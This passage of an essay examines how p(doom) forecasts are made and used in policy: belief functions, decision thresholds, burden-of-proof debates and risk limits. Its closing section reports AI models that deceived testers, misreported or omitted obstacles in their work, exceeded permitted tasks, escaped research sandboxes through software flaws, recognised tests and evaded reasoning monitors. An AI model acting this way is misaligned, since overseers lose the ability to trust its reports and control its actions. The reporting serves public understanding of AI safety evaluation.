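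Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, lower than either expert's estimate, because it treats both experts as having found evidence against catastrophe. That makes sense if they started at 50%. If both had started at 1%, and independent discoveries had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, ordinary probability theory would put the combined figure at 81%. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like an average. If both experts are 30% reliable, this method gives a belief of 0.052.

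Dempster's rule can also produce a confident answer that neither of two experts believes. Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose best-known example involves two doctors diagnosing a patient. One gives meningitis a 99% probability and a brain tumour 1%. The other gives concussion 99% and a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.01% and treats the remaining 99.99% as ignorance.

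If each doctor lowers the 99% to 98% and admits 1% ignorance, Dempster's rule reduces the belief in a tumour from 100% to 1.5%. Experts on AI risk also disagree sharply, so a small change in their stated certainty could also change their combined belief greatly.

Pearl mainly objects that belief measures the chance that the evidence *proves* something, while decision makers usually need the chance that it is *true*. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his belief that he will win is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees it. If he learns which sandwich Mary made, his belief rises to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey, because one result of the toss would then guarantee a win. Someone who acted on such beliefs might pay to find out what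 was in the sandwich, although the answer couldn't affect the chance of winning.

Pearl also shows that the gap between belief and plausibility can disappear while the ignorance remains. In his example, three prisoners are equally likely to be guilty, and a jailer names the second as innocent. We don't know whom the jailer would have named if the first prisoner were guilty, so the chance that the first prisoner is guilty could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both belief and plausibility. Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl adds that the methods for combining evidence can't make use of this richness. Pearl's criticism weakens Lohn's calculations more than it weakens Lohn's advice that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each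 side.

### Do these methods make the estimates less arbitrary?

Ranges and triplets can stop forecasters from claiming more precision than they have. If the evidence supports a p(doom) between 6% and 21%, a critic can fairly call 13% arbitrary, but that isn't a reason to reject the range. Lohn's extra questions would also help distinguish a forecaster who has weighed strong evidence on both sides from one who has little evidence at all.

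But these methods don't provide any new evidence. Lohn admits that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be equally sceptical of them. Experts have less practice at estimating belief and plausibility, which could make their estimates less accurate. Lohn suggests that the estimates might be more accurate if it is easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether a prediction is true. Judging reliability often works for witnesses in court, but nobody has found a way to identify reliable forecasters of AI catastrophe.

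Some of the new numbers are also easy to misunderstand. In Lohn's example of a person who knows almost nothing, catastrophe is 99.7% plausible, but avoiding catastrophe is 99.9% plausible. A newspaper that printed only the first figure would alarm its readers needlessly. Lohn accepts that high plausibility figures could lead to more aggressive policies. He says his main reason for moving away from probability is to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to improve accuracy.

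A forecaster could use a triplet to show how much the lack of a validated measure of controllability weakens her estimate. Instead of "10%", she might report [0.02, 0.18, 0.8]. By Lohn's formula her probability is still 10%, but the 0.8 shows that she considers herself mostly ignorant. If researchers later developed a good measure and found that people could control advanced AI, much of the 0.8 would become evidence against catastrophe. Until then, she might find the choice of 0.8 over 0.6 as hard to justify as the original 10%.

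## What the estimates can be used for in decisions

A p(doom) estimate may be precise enough for a decision even if the forecaster can't say whether it is nearer 6% or 21%. An umbrella is worth carrying whether the chance of rain is 40% or 90%. Whether an estimate is good enough to act on depends on what the action would require giving up, how much it would achieve, and whether the person acting has to justify the decision to anyone else.

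### When a rough number is enough

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and the precaution halves the chance of one. These figures are only illustrations. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, taking it saves 0.5 × p × 1,000 units on average, or 500p. That is more than the cost whenever p is above 0.2%. In general, if the precaution costs c, the catastrophe costs L and the precaution removes a fraction r of the risk, it pays above a threshold of

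p* = c / (r × L)

| P(doom) without the precaution | Average saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| 0.12% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 4 |
| 20% | 100 | 99 |

Someone whose estimate runs from 1% to 20% should take the precaution, because the whole range is above the threshold. A range of 0.01% to 1% doesn't settle the choice, and neither does the narrower range of 0.1% to 0.3%, because both include the threshold. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts gave median extinction probabilities of 0.38% and 3%, which both support the precaution despite differing by a factor of eight. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration couldn't agree on it, because their estimates of 0.12% and 20% fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

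The threshold depends on the policy. If the precaution cost 50 units, perhaps because it meant giving up much of the economic benefit of AI for years, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above 10%, and a range of 1% to 20% would no longer be enough to decide whether to take it. The threshold is also 10% for a precaution that costs 1 unit but removes only a hundredth of the risk. A policy that is as likely to raise the risk by half as to cut it by half doesn't change the risk on average, so no p(doom) can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, so a higher estimate wouldn't persuade them to support restrictions. They disagree with people who favour restrictions at least as much about how far restrictions would reduce the risk (r) as about how likely a catastrophe is (p).

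When a range includes the threshold, better information may be worth paying for. Suppose a government thinks estimates of 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right. The average is 0.505%, so it should take the original precaution, for an average net gain of about 1.5 units. If it could first find out which estimate was right, it would take the precaution only in the 1% case, and its average gain would be 2 units. The information is therefore worth up to about half a unit, almost half the cost of the precaution. A measure of controllability could be valuable for this reason, but it would be worth nothing for this decision to a government that was sure the risk was between 1% and 20%.

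### What a government owes the people it restricts

This calculation might satisfy someone who is spending their own money, but governments restrict other people. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit anyone's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say a government has a greater need to explain a policy that places a heavy burden, mostly on a few people. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and researchers who use these models would lose a lot, and a government that cited a 10% chance of catastrophe would have to tell them where that estimate came from.

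Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Forecasting attracts many people who already worry about existential risk. They add that a high p(doom) seems to have become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment to the cause. They accept that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave these aside because the high estimates are the ones people use to justify restrictions.

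Selection effects like these are plausible, but they suggest only the direction of the error, not its size. Even if 10% is ten times too high, the precaution in the example is still worth taking at 1%. The direction is also uncertain, because the XPT's superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the essay agreed, but replied that because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also do more good than harm if it is high. A policy can meet both conditions and still be inadequate. Requiring companies to report serious accidents, for example, would cost little and be useful whatever the risk, but if the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a government that did nothing else would be making a terrible mistake.

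The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that when doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because they have nothing better. Leaving AI companies alone is a choice of this kind. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk. They need a very good argument, because the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

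Price borrows two examples from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency departments treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse than treating a false alarm. Criminal courts require strong evidence to convict, even though this lets some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is much worse. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect treat a restriction on AI like a conviction, while Price treats a warning about AI like chest pain, which doctors act on even when the evidence is weak.

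The threshold formula can include both kinds of mistake, since the harm of an unnecessary restriction is part of c. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think people deserve a justification they could accept, even for a restriction that would do more good than harm on average. If the government does nothing, though, other people bear the risk. Someone who reasonably puts that risk at 5% could object to being exposed to it for the sake of products they never asked for, and telling them that the risk is negligible would also rely on a controversial belief. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a stronger justification for restricting people than for failing to protect them. Many people would agree, but states routinely restrict some people to protect others, and they limit a factory's fumes without requiring its neighbours to prove that the fumes will kill them.

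Another reply is that stated probabilities make decision makers accountable. If a minister calls the risk "low", it is unclear what would prove her wrong. If she says it is 0.1%, and that a precaution is worthwhile only above 0.2%, her critics can challenge either figure.

The space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, shows how useful numerical risk estimates can be. Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is about 22% if the engineers' figure is right and 0.025% if the managers' is, so the loss was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. If the managers had only said "safe"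 and the engineers "risky", nobody could have worked out how badly the managers had done. AI forecasters can't be tested this way on extinction, but they can be tested on the smaller failures they expect to come first.

People can also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Khan might have told her listeners more by also saying which policies she thought a 15% risk would justify.

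### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people reason about AI in the same way. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which makes L enormous. If L is a quadrillion units instead of 1,000, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 2 in a quadrillion. Someone who accepts that figure for L doesn't need to estimate p(doom), because 10% and one in a trillion lead to the same decision.

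Price replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The calculation also doesn't need to include future generations or infinite quantities. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected loss of 80 million lives, which is enough to justify large precautions, just as a 1% chance of a crash would be enough to ground an airline.

This is a good answer to anyone who accepts the probabilities. It won't convince Narayanan and Kapoor. They agree that a 1% risk of such a catastrophe would have drastic implications, so they want to see where the 1% comes from. A con artist can claim a probability of 10% as easily as one in a trillion. Price admits that any practical response to far-fetched threats has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. Many of those warning about AI are leading scientists in the field, but they have no record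 of estimating such risks accurately.

### Forecasts that include the response

Most p(doom)s are predictions of what will happen, so they allow for whatever people will do to prevent a catastrophe. This makes them poor guides to what people should do. In the table, two forecasters both give an 80% chance that governments will impose strict safety rules.

| | Risk with strict rules | Risk without them | P(doom) |
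|---|---|---|---|
| Rules work | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Rules don't matter | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Both forecasters report 5%, but one thinks the rules would remove 20 percentage points of risk and the other thinks they would remove none. A forecast can also become wrong because people act on it. If governments find 5% reassuring and the chance of strict rules falls to 20%, the first forecaster's p(doom) rises to 17%.

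Another reader of AI as Normal Technology illustrates this problem with an asteroid. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid on course for the Earth, the chance of one killing us would be close to zero, but that wouldn't be a reason not to deflect them. Astronomers avoid this mistake by estimating the risk as if nobody would intervene. AI has no such baseline, because people create the risk, and companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful. The reader concludes that probabilities are useless for decisions about AI.

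That conclusion is too strong, because a government needs to compare the policies it could adopt, not to know the risk in a world where nobody tries to make AI safe. Forecasters can estimate the probability of catastrophe with and without government licensing of the most powerful models. LEAP also makes conditional forecasts, but they depend on whether AI progress is slow or rapid, which a government only partly controls.

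The probability of catastrophe given that a policy is adopted can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very dangerous or fairly safe, and strict rules would halve the risk in either case, from 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.5%. Governments can partly tell which situation they are in, so they adopt the rules 90% of the time if AI is very dangerous and 10% of the time if it is fairly safe. Catastrophe then follows in about 9% of the cases with strict rules and 2.9% of the cases without them. The rules appear to triple the risk because governments mostly adopt them when AI is very dangerous, just as people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home because they are already ill. A forecaster asked for the probability of catastrophe "given that governments adopt strict rules" could correctly answer 9%, and a careless reader might conclude that the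 rules are dangerous. It is better to ask what would happen if a government adopted the rules on a particular date, whatever it had learnt about the danger by then.

### Asking about policies instead

Some people who are very worried about AI also want to stop asking for p(doom). Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests asking people instead for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. In his view, turning intuitions into numbers can distort them. Another complaint is that a single number leaves out the reasoning behind it, so two people who both say 20% may wrongly assume they agree.

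A question about policy at least leads to a discussion of what to do. People who can't agree on a principle, such as the value of free speech, can sometimes agree quickly on a specific rule. Answers to Yudkowsky's question might also show that someone with a p(doom) of 5% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% want the same treaty.

Other people in AI safety have raised several objections to his wording. It doesn't specify who would adopt the policy, and an international treaty is very different from a rule inside one company. If two policies would each prevent extinction, neither is necessary. Several partial measures might work together, though the question could allow for this by counting them as one policy. There is also no merit in doing only the minimum to prevent extinction. And people's answers depend on their theories of AI, just as their p(doom)s do, so the question may not reveal those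 theories any better than asking for a p(doom).

The main objection here is that the word "prevent" in Yudkowsky's question leaves out a probability. If a treaty cut the risk from 30% to 2%, some people would say it prevented extinction and others would say it didn't. People know from experience that a new hinge usually fixes a door, so they don't need to hear that it has a 97% chance of working. This comparison is one defence of Yudkowsky's wording, but governments have no such experience with preventing extinction from AI. A government choosing between a cheap policy that might work and an expensive one that probably would needs to know roughly how much each would reduce the risk. Yudkowsky's question gets rid of the headline figure, but anyone using the answers will need conditional probabilities.

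Yudkowsky has also suggested asking for the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon, using present techniques under present conditions. This question is an improvement because it states its assumptions. Critics object that developers will use whatever techniques exist at the time, so the answer could be much higher than the actual risk, and journalists would probably quote it without the conditions.

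Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to predict AI's abilities and economic effects instead of catastrophe, because forecasters can build up a record on those. The wording of such forecasts can still mislead. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought such a weak definition made the forecast almost useless for policy.

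### Limits on risk

Some industries have numerical limits on the risk of disaster. European and American regulators expect makers of large passenger aircraft to show that each type of failure that would destroy the plane will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Each figure refers to a specific event over a specific amount of use, and engineers can check a design against it with fault trees.

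Price suggests commercial aviation as a starting point for judging AI risk. From about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, he estimates one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

It isn't clear what in AI would count as a flight under a limit of one in ten million per flight. If it is everything people do with AI until 2100, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38,000 times the limit. If it is the release of one powerful model, and companies release a hundred a year, the limit allows a total risk of about 0.07% by 2100. Another proposal is to keep the risk from AI no higher than the background risk of nuclear war, but people disagree about that risk too. Under Tegmark's Compton constant proposal, companies would have to calculate the probability of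 losing control, but a regulator would still have to decide what probability is acceptable.

The lack of a validated measure of controllability is a much bigger problem for these limits than for p(doom). A rough estimate can be enough to show that a precaution is worthwhile. But to show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 10 million, a company has to rule out a risk of 1 in a million, and no expert's judgement is that precise. Showing that the system meets the limit by testing alone would take about 30 million trials without a failure, and even that would prove nothing if the system recognised that it was being tested. Aircraft makers rely on known failure rates for a new design's parts instead of flying it for billions of hours, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

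A strict limit could still put the burden of proof on companies, since a regulator could refuse to let a company release a system without evidence that it meets the limit. A limit as low as Price's would probably amount to a ban on the most powerful systems, so Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification would apply to the limit as well.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies can also set limits on how a model may behave in tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go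 beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

None of these reports mentions a probability of catastrophe, and OpenAI didn't need one to postpone the release. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product even if it could never threaten humanity, and a delay is far less disruptive than halting AI development. But the company still had to weigh the new model's greater persistence on difficult tasks against control over what it did. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to make a model persist through obstacles without letting it exceed its permission.

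OpenAI made a similar decision about training its most capable models, which it had paused after one gained limited internet access in September. It had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

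On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as its most capable model for complex professional projects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which says that the model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the areas in which GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI shelved, had fallen short. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 was better or worse than GPT-6.1. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

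The same report says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. The less OpenAI can trust its tests, the more it will have to judge how likely a good result is to be false and how bad the consequences would then be.
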